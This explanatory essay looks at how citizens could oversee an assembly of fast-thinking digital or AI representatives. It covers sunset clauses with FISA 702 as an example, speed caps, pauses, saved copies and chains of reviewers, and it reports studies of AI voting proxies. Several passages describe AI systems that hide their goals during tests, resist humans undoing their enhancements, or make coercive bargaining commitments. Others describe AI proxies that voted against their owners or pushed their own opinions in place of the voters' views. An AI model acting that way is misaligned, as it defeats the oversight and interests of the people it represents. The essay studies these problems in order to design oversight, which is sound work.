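Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies make phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

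The next deadline was 20 April 2026. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) reports that the House voted down both an unchanged 18-month renewal and a five-year renewal with some changes. Congress then moved the deadline to 30 April. On 29 April, the House passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up. According to The Washington Times (2026), Congress instead extended the deadline by another 45 days, with the House voting 261 to 111 in favour.

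Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that negotiators were moving towards a compromise on renewing the surveillance law when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, and it lapsed on 12 June. The expiry date let them respond to a change in who would use the law, though the law itself had not changed. Citizens would want the same chance to withdraw a power if a fast-thinking assembly's values changed while its laws stayed the same.

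The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any court order in force when the law ended stays valid until the order expires. A court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until March 2027, about nine months after the lapse. For a representative at s = 1,000, those nine months would last about 760 subjective years. Two senior senators also asked for a draft executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

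Congress had still not restored Section 702 by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took over in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects to this timing because the incoming majority would probably reform the programme. Supporters of a renewal can therefore choose when to seek it, and an assembly that thinks much faster than citizens would have far more thinking time to work out the best date.

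### When renewal is a formality

Parliaments often renew security laws with little debate. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes several British examples. In 2003, only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke in a debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. The following year, Britain's highest court found that this power violated human rights. In 2006, thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing the control orders that replaced it. Ten years later, a committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of the scheme that followed control orders. Members of both houses complained that the government had given them too little information to judge such laws.

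*Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, by McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), cites the criticism that an expiry date is the "spoonful of sugar" that gets a bad law through parliament. An assembly could make its most shocking proposals easier to accept in the same way, by offering each one as a five-year trial. If voters renewed 95 per cent of these laws at each expiry, the laws would last 100 years on average.

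An approaching expiry date tends to mobilise a law's supporters more than its critics. In *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) looked at nine countries and the European Union and found only limited effects on the burden of regulation. A sunset clause formally makes supporters prove that a rule is worth keeping, but the agencies and interest groups that wanted the rule have expertise and allies, and the deadline gives them a reason to use both. Those who would gain from the rule's end seldom have similar expertise or allies.

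Official figures look better for rules that ministers and agencies make under powers delegated by a parliament. *Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit* (Hoffmann and Kullas, 2026), written for a German foundation that represents family businesses and wants less bureaucracy, compares several systems.

| Place | What comes up for review | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | State agencies, usually every 12 years | 7% of reviews led to outright abolition, 9% to abolition with a transfer or merger |
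| Australia | Government rules, which expire after 10 years | 20% lapsed, 17% repealed without replacement, 23% replaced |
| South Korea | Government rules, usually reviewed every 5 years without automatic expiry | About 20% abolished or relaxed |
| Idaho | All state agency rules, after they lapsed in 2019 | Rulebook fell from 8,553 to 5,318 pages |

These percentages measure different things. An Australian rule that lapsed may have been obsolete for years, and fewer pages of rules in Idaho may not mean less work for the people who must follow them. Still, the Australian and Texan figures suggest that renewal is far from automatic when officials must examine each rule or agency and publish their findings.

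In Virginia, the review of regulations depended heavily on supervision. Agencies had to review their rules every four years, but many skipped the review or ticked a box to confirm that a rule was still necessary. In 2022 the governor set up an office to check their work, with standard forms, targets and public scores. By the former governor's count, agencies then removed or eased 36 per cent of their requirements. Hoffmann and Kullas conclude that review works best when a powerful office enforces it, somebody independent can reject a poor evaluation, and the public can see the results.

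A fast assembly should not evaluate its own laws when they come up for renewal. At a speedup of s = 1,000, a five-year clause gives members 5,000 subjective years to entrench a law and prepare the case for renewing it. They could decide in the first week what data to collect, and commission studies that make the law look good. Citizens should therefore choose the test for renewal when they first approve the law, and have ordinary-speed officials collect the evidence.

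### The renewal workload

Each law that citizens renew comes up for renewal again later, so the number of renewals due each year grows even if representatives pass the same number of new laws every year. Suppose representatives pass L laws a year, each lasts T years, and citizens renew all of them. No renewals fall due for the first T years, and then L fall due each year. After 2T years, the number rises to 2L a year, because the oldest laws need their second renewal while younger ones need their first. After kT years, it is kL a year.

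With five new laws a year and a five-year limit, the workload grows like this.

| Years | New laws a year | Renewals a year | Total decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6–10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 11–15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 16–20 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Suppose an electorate can judge ten questions a year, and every law needs its approval and expires after five years unless renewed. If representatives propose five new laws a year and voters approve and renew them all, the electorate reaches its limit in the sixth year, when it must judge five new laws and five renewals. From the eleventh year, ten laws come up for renewal each year, which leaves no time to judge new ones.

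The workload levels off if some laws lapse. If citizens renew a share r of the laws that fall due, the number of renewal decisions a year approaches

L(1 + r + r² + …) = L / (1 − r).

If laws expire after a fixed term unless citizens renew them, and citizens renew half of those that come up, they will eventually have to decide on twice as many laws each year as representatives newly pass. If they renew nine in ten, they will have to decide on ten times as many. At that rate, an electorate that can make ten decisions a year could keep up in the long run only if representatives passed fewer than one new law a year. For a given renewal rate, a longer term postpones this workload but doesn't reduce it.

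At s = 1,000, the assembly could pass 50,000 laws a year if laws took effect unless citizens objected. Five years later, 50,000 renewals would fall due every year. If each needed a popular vote, all but ten a year would lapse unread. If the assembly could renew its own laws, one member could give each of them an hour's thought and finish in about two calendar days. That review would be more careful than most laws get, but it would be done by the same representatives citizens were trying to check.

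Some countries reduce legislators' work by treating silence as consent. Under Britain's "negative procedure", a ministerial order takes effect unless either house objects. If a government renews an expiring law this way, the law stays in force when legislators do nothing, as it would without a sunset clause.

### Which clock should run

An expiry date can be set by the calendar, the members' subjective time or the number of decisions they have taken. The table compares the three, assuming as before that the assembly makes 50 × s decisions a year.

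| Speed ratio | What members experience in five calendar years | Calendar time until five subjective years pass | Calendar time until 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| s = 10 | 50 years | 6 months | 2 years |
| s = 1,000 | 5,000 years | 44 hours | 7 days |
| s = 1,000,000 | 5 million years | 3 minutes | 11 minutes |

Sunset clauses that expire on a calendar date suit citizens, who can plan for a vote and see some results first. But a representative who thinks 1,000 times faster than citizens (s = 1,000) can drift a thousand times more before that date than one who thinks at human speed.

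Subjective time is a better measure of drift than calendar time because it counts how long the members have had to change. But beyond a speedup of about s = 10, citizens could not vote often enough to keep up. Members could also slow the clock by splitting into many copies that run at human speed, since each copy's clock would record only one year per calendar year. Limiting the copies' combined thinking time would prevent this, but the total would overstate how far any single copy had drifted.

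Counting decisions limits how much the assembly can do between two votes. Members allowed 1,000 decisions would have to choose the ones that mattered, but they could also pack fifty measures into each. Citizens would do better to count what they care about, such as money moved or legal rights changed, because splitting or combining measures doesn't change those totals.

A sunset clause can also combine the three clocks. A power could expire after a year, or earlier if the assembly had spent 1 per cent of the budget under it. If the assembly reached the spending limit first, the power would stop until the next scheduled vote, so a fast assembly could not force citizens to vote every week.

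### One vote on the whole authority

Citizens could put an expiry date on the assembly's authority to make laws, rather than on each of its thousands of laws. They would then answer one question a year, however fast the assembly worked, and have nine of their ten yearly decisions left for other matters.

England used sunset clauses to control its army. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gave the Crown the legal power to discipline a standing army for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted to keep his army had to call Parliament regularly. The United States Constitution similarly forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Legislators only had to decide whether the army should continue, not review every order a general had given.

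A sunset clause differs from recall of the whole assembly because nobody has to detect a betrayal or organise a petition. Citizens who are uneasy but can't say why can vote against renewal. They can also base their vote on random audits, which are good at showing whether an assembly has gone wrong in general.

A single vote also doesn't let citizens judge an assembly's decisions separately. An assembly that has cured three diseases and quietly moved the pension money might deserve praise for the cures and dismissal for moving the money, but citizens can only keep or dismiss it. Its members could also save popular measures for the month before the vote, and at s = 1,000 they would have 82 subjective years in that month to perfect them.

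Citizens could reduce this problem by dividing the authority into subjects, such as pensions, energy and the treatment of digital minds. With ten subjects and a five-year limit, two would come up for review each year. Texas similarly spreads reviews of its 134 agencies and other bodies over 12 years, or about 22 every two years, regardless of how many rules each agency makes. Five years is still 5,000 subjective years at s = 1,000, so a subject where a mistake would be dangerous should come up for review every year.

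Citizens must also decide what happens to existing laws when the authority behind them lapses. If the laws stay in force, refusing to renew that authority prevents new harmful laws but keeps the old ones. If they all expire, whoever can write replacements fastest gains power. In 2019 Idaho's legislature quarrelled and failed to pass the yearly bill that renewed the state's administrative rules. All of them expired, which let the governor rebuild the rulebook from scratch. After a similar lapse, an assembly at s = 1,000 could write a complete new code overnight, so only officials who think at ordinary speed should be able to make temporary rules.

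### What expiry cannot reach

A law's expiry does not undo what was done while it was in force. When Section 702 lapsed, the agencies did not have to return the messages they had already collected. If a five-year law lets the assembly sell the state's power stations, the state does not get them back when the law expires. Similarly, if a law lets members permanently fix their successors' values, those values stay fixed after it expires. Citizens therefore need to be able to veto such acts before they happen.

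Dependence is harder to prevent because it can grow without anyone intending it. Suppose the pension transfer begins as a five-year trial that funds a million digital minds running at s = 1,000. By the end, they have lived for 5,000 subjective years, formed friendships and planned for a future. If the law lapses, nobody pays for their hardware. Citizens who would have refused the trial at the start may now feel bound to renew it, and they may be right. They can keep the choice open by requiring the assembly to set aside enough money at the start to keep every mind it creates running after the trial ends. The trial's budget would then be much larger, but closer to its real cost.

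Citizens should put expiry dates on the powers they grant, but some laws, including the limits they set on representatives, should not lapse. Australia exempted its main migration and company regulations from expiry because people and businesses needed to plan around them. A rule that stops the assembly from spending pension money on itself needs even more protection. If that rule had an expiry date, members who opposed it would only have to prevent a renewal, which is much easier than winning a repeal.

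The same reasoning applies to limits on citizens. If a law against cruelty to digital minds lapsed because voters were tired or distracted, the digital minds would suffer rather than the voters.

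## Pausing, slowing and restoring fast representatives

A sunset clause can end a law, but the assembly that wrote the law keeps thinking and changing at full speed. Because emulations and AI systems run on computers, citizens could also control when and how fast the members run. Operators could slow them down, pause them, or start a copy saved at an earlier date. Ordinary politics has no close equivalent, since members of a parliament can still change their minds while it is adjourned.

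### Speed caps

A speed cap sets the highest speed ratio at which representatives may run. To choose one, citizens decide how much subjective time, D, members may live through between two votes on the assembly's authority. If those votes are T calendar years apart, the cap is

s = D / T.

With a limit of 20 subjective years between votes, members may run at s = 20 if citizens vote every year, but at only s = 5 if they vote every four years. To keep the assembly at s = 1,000 under the same limit, citizens would have to vote every week.

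A cap often slows work less than it slows thinking. The housing policy in the earlier example, which needs a 10-day trial, takes about 10 days at s = 1,000 and 19 days at s = 10, so thinking a hundred times more slowly adds only about nine days. Moral philosophy needs no trial, so it would take a hundred times longer, but citizens need a long time to judge its conclusions anyway.

Ordinary-speed operators could enforce the cap by controlling the hardware. For an emulation, they can measure how many seconds of brain activity the computer simulates in each real second. An AI system has no such natural measure of speed, and a better algorithm may let it do more thinking on the same chips, so the operators would have to revise its cap often.

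Members could also get around a speed cap by splitting into many slower copies. The cap would still limit how far each copy drifted, but citizens would need to limit the number of copies too, to prevent a flood of proposals.

A yearly allowance of subjective time would be more flexible than a fixed cap. An allowance of about 20 subjective years would let a member run at s = 1,000 for one week, perhaps to work on a difficult treaty, and at human speed for the other 51. Citizens could then schedule their vote for just after the fast week, when the member is most likely to have changed.

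### Pausing the assembly while citizens decide

Operators could also stop the members during a referendum campaign. They would save each member's state, halt the computers, and restart them once citizens had voted. The members would then experience no time during a 100-day campaign, instead of 274 years at s = 1,000, and would not have changed between making the proposal and hearing the result. They also couldn't use the campaign to write a personal letter to every voter.

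But a paused member can't answer questions. Citizens might do better to slow the assembly to human speed during the campaign. The members would then age 100 days, and they could attend hearings and answer questions at the citizens' pace.

Pauses don't limit drift much unless they take up most of the year. An assembly that runs at speed s for a share f of the time has an average speed of f × s. Pausing it for two 100-day campaigns a year would stop it for 200 days, but at s = 1,000 its members would still live through 452 years in the remaining 165 days. To limit them to 20 years, operators would have to pause them for all but a week of the year.

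Somebody must also be able to order an unscheduled pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting a supervisor of an AI laboratory order a short emergency stop, which only an independent body could extend. They also want officials to record and review decisions not to act. They note that the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

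### What trading halts show

Stock exchanges have long halted fast trading to give people time to think. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that exchanges set the trigger for a halt in advance, so that nobody has to choose it in a panic.

A very short halt can sometimes be enough to steady a falling market. On 6 May 2010 the main futures contract on American shares fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. An automatic rule then stopped trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon recovered. But the halt did not cover individual shares, and some of them went on falling. Exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades made in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

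Longer halts have a mixed record. In March 2020 American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the S&P 500 index had fallen 7 per cent. On three of those days the index ended lower than it was at the halt, though it might have fallen further without one. On 24 August 2015 exchanges imposed 1,278 five-minute halts on 471 shares and funds. Traders normally price a fund by adding up the value of the shares it holds, which was difficult when so many of those shares had stopped trading. The assembly's decisions also depend on one another, so pausing only some of its members could leave the others working with missing information.

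Traders can keep thinking during a trading halt. Likewise, if citizens blocked only the assembly's acts for 15 minutes, members at s = 1,000 would have about ten subjective days to plan their next move. If operators paused the members themselves, the members couldn't plan during the pause.

### A compulsory wait before a decision takes effect

A compulsory wait delays an approved measure for a fixed time while the members keep running. It gives citizens time to find flaws, go to court or prepare for the change. Ports similarly held ships in quarantine outside the harbour, because finding out whether they carried disease took longer than sailing in.

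Suppose reviewers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a serious flaw on each day that they look. The chance that they discover it during a wait of n days is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 79 per cent for 30 days and 95 per cent for 60. The members' speed doesn't enter this formula, so a wait can be as useful at s = 1,000,000 as at s = 10, provided that somebody is looking.

Blockchain organisations have tested such waits with real money. Their members hold funds in common and vote on how to use them, and software carries out the result automatically. In June 2016 a thief took about $50 million in ether, a digital currency, from one of these organisations, The DAO. Its rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks. On 20 July most operators of the Ethereum network adopted new software that returned it to the investors. A minority kept the old version running because they thought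 nobody should rewrite the record of transactions.

Beanstalk, a similar organisation, required a wait before members could approve an emergency proposal, but it needed one between approval and execution. Members had a day to read a proposal, after which a two-thirds majority could approve it and carry it out immediately, leaving the others no time to react. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal, waited a day, borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds to acquire the votes, and took roughly $80 million.

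Voters must also be sure that what takes effect is what they approved. In May 2023 members of Tornado Cash approved a proposal that its author described as similar to an earlier one. The author then replaced its code and used the new version to create 1.2 million votes for himself, enough to control the organisation.

Mandatory delays can do harm in an emergency. In September 2021 a faulty update to Compound, a lending service, began giving away tokens that were meant to last for years, putting some $80 million at risk. Nobody could stop the payments, and any correction had to go through a seven-day process. Citizens could reduce this danger by letting officials who think at ordinary speed suspend a new measure immediately, while still requiring the assembly to wait before starting one. They would have to exempt essential payments, because suspending pensions can do as much harm as misspending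 them.

### Consulting a saved copy

If operators save a copy of each member on election day, citizens can later ask that copy to judge how the member has changed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how this could be done, as part of an argument that advanced AI would probably allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Computers can store a mind without error by keeping several versions and correcting any that differ. When a difficult question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a judgment.

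The copy's values may still change as it learns about the case, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. If the verdict depends on the order, the copies aren't judging the case only on its merits. In the pension case, operators might start 20 copies of a member, telling ten about the suffering of digital minds first and ten about the risk to pensioners first. If nine of the first group approve the transfer and only two of the second do, citizens learn little about what the elected member would have thought. If 17 of the 20 reject it, citizens have good evidence that the member has changed.

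They describe another test, in which a limited AI system looks for a short, accurate summary of the later member's reasoning that would make the earlier copy reject that reasoning. For instance, the summary might be that the member now values a pensioner's remaining years less than a digital mind's. If the earlier copy hears this and is confident that the member has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, citizens should take that seriously. The summaries must be accurate, because a hostile summary can make almost any reasoning sound bad.

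Saved copies could also replace members before they drift. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines officials who each work for a short time and are then replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state. Their values would have little time to change. But a fresh copy knows nothing of what its predecessors did, so it must read their notes. If each copy serves one subjective year and leaves notes that take a month to read, then after twelve replacements the newcomer would spend its whole term reading. At s = 1,000, the assembly would reach that point in about four and a half days. Shorter notes would help, but predecessors would choose what to leave out, and could pass on their new values that way.

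### Why the earlier self should have authority

The case for consulting a saved copy of a representative is that citizens voted for that earlier version, so the copy is the best available evidence of what they chose. It can also spend subjective months on an argument in a single afternoon, which the voters can't. But the current version knows more, and may be right to have dropped an early conviction. For the same reason, nobody normally thinks that people of 50 need permission from themselves at 20.

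That case supports asking the copy for advice or letting it send a question back to the citizens, but not giving it the last word. Citizens change too, and after 20 years a copy from the first election may understand them no better than the current member does. If Switzerland had saved copies of its male voters in 1959 and required their consent to later reforms, those copies might have blocked women's suffrage in 1971, when most living voters supported it.

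Finnveden and colleagues recognise that it is hard to tell drift in judgment from a proper response to new information. They think the answer depends on the goal the institution wants to preserve. A copy that must study for 50 subjective years before it can follow the member's argument may change as much as the member did, but one that studies for only a week may reject an insight it hasn't understood.

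An institution that feared drift above all could prevent it by never letting its judges hear a disturbing argument. Finnveden and colleagues describe how simple AI systems could recognise such arguments and keep everyone else away from them. In an extreme case, the institution would stop philosophy, and perhaps technological progress as well. Even an incoherent set of values could then survive, because nobody would examine it. Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would do this, and see more promise in one that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

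Shulman warns that the same saved copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian one, perhaps with a loyal copy watching each resident. So whoever chooses which copies to save, and when to restore them, has power over the whole system. Citizens could limit that power by saving new copies at every election, letting each serve as a judge for only a term or two, and allowing a popular vote to overrule any of them.

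### What a pause or a reset costs the member

Pausing a member may harm her relationships, even though she doesn't feel bored or lonely while paused. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on how to measure well-being over time, observes that a love that lasts for decades gives a life more meaning than one that lasts for months. Suppose operators pause one member for 100 days while her husband keeps running at s = 1,000. When she returns, he will have lived 274 years without her. Pausing couples and friends together would avoid most of this harm.

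A reset is much more serious because it removes everything the member has lived through since the copy was made. Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives it. Shulman cites a 2009 survey on a related puzzle, about a machine that destroys somebody's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A little over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Some people might regard losing one day as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, but at s = 1,000 a weekly reset would remove 19 years of experience.

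Shulman expects some emulations would agree to be deleted for a cause they shared. But members who agree on election day give up years they haven't yet lived, and may feel differently after living them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, though they think it may be possible to design AI systems that resets don't harm.

Operators could retire drifted members instead of deleting them. A retired member running at human speed needs about a thousandth of the hardware of one running at s = 1,000. If the state replaced all 100 members every week for four years, it would have about 20,800 retired members, who together would need about as much hardware as 21 serving members. That is a manageable amount, but the retired members would soon form a large community with shared interests and perhaps a grievance.

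### Chains of reviewers at intermediate speeds

Citizens who can't follow a very fast assembly could rely on a chain of reviewers who run at speeds between theirs and the assembly's. If citizens run at s = 1 and representatives at s = 1,000,000, the chain has six tenfold steps. A reviewer at s = 100,000 follows the assembly's work and reports to one at s = 10,000, and so on down to a reviewer at s = 10, who reports to citizens. In one calendar day the representatives live through 2,700 years, the fastest reviewer through 270 years and the slowest through ten days. If each reviewer spends the same share of time reading, every report must leave out about nine-tenths of the one before.

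An error anywhere in the chain can mislead the citizens. If each link reports faithfully with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all six do is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that each link has two independent reviewers and passes on an accurate report if at least one of them is faithful.

| Chance that a reviewer reports faithfully | All six links work, one reviewer each | All six links work, two reviewers each |
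|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 94% |
| 95% | 74% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 94% | 99.9% |

Two reviewers help greatly under these assumptions, but the assumptions are generous. Reviewers who share a background may make the same mistakes, and when two disagree, somebody slower must work out which is right. Using fewer, larger steps doesn't clearly help. Three steps of a hundredfold each do better than six of tenfold each only if each larger step is faithful more than 90 per cent of the time, even though its reviewer must leave out 99 per cent of the material.

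The reviewers also drift. At s = 100,000, a reviewer lives through 20 years in less than two hours. The fastest reviewers would therefore have to be replaced with saved copies many times a day, which brings back the problem of the notes.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a related design for enhancing the intelligence of emulations. The project first gives an enhancement to a few of them, and a panel of colleagues who haven't had it studies the effects. Each panel judges minds only slightly more capable than its members. The other emulations receive the enhancement only if the panel finds no corruption. Those found to be corrupt get no further enhancements and can no longer take part in important decisions.

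Bostrom's panels can stop the process at every step, unlike reviewers who only pass reports on to citizens. He would also keep some of the original, unmodified emulations on the panel through many enhancements, with the power to reverse earlier ones, so a flaw that one panel misses may still be found later. An assembly could copy this by raising its speed in stages, from s = 10 to s = 100 and so on, and keeping some reviewers at the original speed throughout.

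Bostrom acknowledges that the design depends on the quality of the tests. Testers can check their methods only on minds that already exist, but must then use them on more capable ones. Small steps and long trials reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a subtle flaw could grow unnoticed until a mind became superintelligent. This should be less of a problem when emulations are only made faster, since a faster emulation has the same kind of mind with more time to think. Members might still hide their goals during a test, so he proposes testing them continuously.

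In a stricter version, each layer of supervisors has at least half as many members as the layer it oversees, and can watch, pause or restore them. Supervision then at most doubles the cost. An assembly of 100 would need 99 reviewers in five layers, but if each layer ran ten times more slowly than the one it oversees, the reviewers would add only about 5 per cent to the hardware bill. Bostrom wonders whether such a hierarchy could last with the slowest and least capable people at the top. If humans tried to undo many enhancements at once, the more capable minds below might resist. He also concedes that the arrangement resembles a labour camp, and says he would at least use volunteers who could leave.

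### Emergencies and rivals

A slow or paused assembly is least useful when events move fast. If a computer attack shuts down the power grid during a pause, citizens may need the assembly's members within minutes. Citizens could keep a small emergency team running with authority to restore services but not to make laws, and let its orders lapse after a few days. An official who thinks at ordinary speed should declare the emergency, because the team might otherwise declare one whenever it wanted to act.

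Rivals who refuse to slow down are harder to deal with. Shulman argues that economies run by emulations might double every few weeks, and that a country that restricted them could soon fall far behind. If two countries start with equal economies, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months, the first will be 64 times as large after a year. A country might avoid this by slowing only its lawmakers and letting its engineers run fast. But its laws would then lag further behind its economy, and private companies might take over decisions that the assembly was too slow to make.

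Rosenbacke and colleagues address a similar problem with AI laboratories, since one that stops alone may lose its position without making the world safer. They propose that binding stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed up, as many treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. Countries could agree to speed caps in the same way, but each would need to inspect the others' computers.

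Slower negotiators could also lose the chance to commit first. Bostrom points out that an AI able to make an unbreakable public commitment might announce that it will refuse any deal that gives it less than 99 per cent of the gains. The other side then has to accept 1 per cent or get nothing. Citizens could protect themselves by publicly ordering their representatives, before any pause begins, to refuse all such offers.

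### Letting fast agents compete while people deliberate

Paul Christiano would let the fast systems keep running and protect people's deliberation from them. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people learn, talk and work out what they want, from competition, in which they try to gain money, votes or military strength. Stopping all competition would be very difficult, since even ordinary economic growth can give one side an advantage later. He proposes instead that each person or group have AI systems that earn money and protect it. People could then take decades to decide what they want before telling their systems how to use the money.

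In the running example, fast agents would trade, run the power grid and defend the country. The citizens would keep the decision about the pension transfer until they had settled their views on digital minds. This would remove much of the danger of drift, because the fast agents would no longer decide what counts as a good result. Christiano also wants people to change themselves slowly, so that they can check at each stage whether they are becoming wiser.

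Persuasion makes the separation difficult. People need to hear one another's arguments to deliberate well, but a competitor can use the same conversations to manipulate them. If agents do whatever the citizens want, a rival's easiest attack may be to change what the citizens want. Christiano admits he has no clean answer, but suggests that groups could deliberate apart for a long time or agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. Groups that stay apart can't learn from each other, though, and may have become hostile by the time they meet again.

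The separation also fails when people's wishes are unclear. Suppose a foreign power offers cheap electricity for 50 years on condition that the country gives digital minds legal rights, and wants an answer by tonight. The agents can't infer what citizens want, because the citizens don't know yet. Asking them would rush the deliberation that the plan was supposed to protect. The agents could refuse every deal that closes off an option, but in fast competition they might then have to refuse many good deals, and sometimes a refusal closes off an option too.

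People might also deliberate less well without outside pressure. Wei Dai, who has debated the plan with Christiano, suspects that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies that lacked them lost out to others, so bad habits might persist without competition. Dai guesses that humanity will lose more than half of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation. Christiano guesses about 20 per cent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. He worries most that people will have their AI systems make a mistaken view permanent, and would restrict some kinds of binding commitment to prevent it.

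## Fast reviewers who work for the citizens

Christiano would have fast agents hold off rivals while people make up their minds. Citizens could also use fast agents to read, test and summarise whatever the assembly produces, while keeping the final say themselves. These agents would be machines, or fast people who answer to the citizens. At s = 1,000, one reviewer running as fast as the assembly could spend a subjective week on each of its 50,000 yearly proposals.

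Fast reviewers could serve as AI proxies, auditors or rival advisers. An AI proxy works for one citizen. Auditors work for everyone, looking for errors and broken rules and raising an alarm when they find any. Rival advisers argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who thinks at ordinary speed.

### How well proxies learn what people want

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a trial of proxies that Hall, the political scientist who has studied liquid democracy, ran with thirty Stanford undergraduates. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that Hall would use their answers as a test. Each student then explained their views to an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which voted on the same proposals. On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin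 tosses.

Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten questions that it expected her to find really hard. The other student told his agent to argue with his answers. Both methods look promising, but the results could still be luck. If every agent had a 62 per cent chance of matching each vote, about one class in forty would produce two or more perfect scores.

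Proxies that are only 62 per cent accurate can still produce the result that most citizens want, because errors that fall evenly on both sides partly cancel out in a large electorate. Suppose 60 per cent of citizens favour a law, and each proxy has a 62 per cent chance of voting as its owner would. Then 52.4 per cent of the proxies vote yes, and the law still passes. Errors that lean one way do more damage. Suppose only 45 per cent of citizens favour the law, and the proxies vote correctly for all of these supporters but wrongly vote yes for a fifth of the opponents. The law then passes with 56 per cent, although the proxies have voted correctly for 89 per cent of citizens.

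Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that an AI model's voting advice tended to err in one direction. They took 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 election and gave Gemini 3 Flash their views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them. The model then recommended a party for each voter. They compared its recommendations with the results of a simple formula that adds up the distances between a voter and a party on the three issues, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about.

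The model and the formula agreed for just under 70 per cent of voters. For a slim majority, the model chose a party closer to the voter's views than the one they had voted for, and people with little education or interest in politics gained most. But the model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza warn that such biases are extremely difficult to trace.

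### Delegate proxies and trustee proxies

Proxies, like elected representatives, can act as delegates or as trustees. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two using 100 invented American voters, whose biographies a language model had written. As delegates, four models predicted how each voter would vote on each policy. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores for each vote as

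u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

and picked the vote with the higher total. The closer α is to 1, the more the distant future counts. Suppose a carbon tax scores 40 in the first period and 70 in each later one, while no tax scores 60 throughout. At α = 1 the tax wins by 390 to 360, and at α = 0.5 it loses by 108 to 118. (A second version simply weighed one short-term score against one long-term score.)

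On policies that experts disagree about, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the trustees that gave the most weight to the long term voted more in line with the models' own opinions. The table shows how often votes matched the opinion a model gave when it wasn't representing anybody.

| | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
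| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

Trustees therefore changed Republicans' votes far more than anyone else's. The larger model from each company also shifted votes further than the smaller one, which is worrying if only a very capable proxy can keep up with the assembly.

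Trustees did better on subjects where experts broadly agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water. Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on all of these subjects, so the trustees may have followed those opinions here too. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served them better.

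In the pension case, a delegate proxy would probably vote against moving money to digital minds, because the idea would shock its owner. A trustee proxy, which might itself be a digital mind, would vote according to its own view of them.

### Proxies that deliberate with one another

Hall next put the students' agents into a simulated legislature to vote on three divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens, which it could trade for votes. The students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared least about and spent the proceeds on the other two. Its owner thought this was exactly what he would have wanted. Another agent voted against all of its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many agents paid for votes they already had. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so this is weak evidence of how agents would bargain over something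 of real value.

In an earlier experiment by Hall, AI agents wrote their own constitution while dividing a budget. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and nearly all the agents' debates were about procedure. So a legislature of proxies could become as hard for citizens to follow as the assembly it was meant to check.

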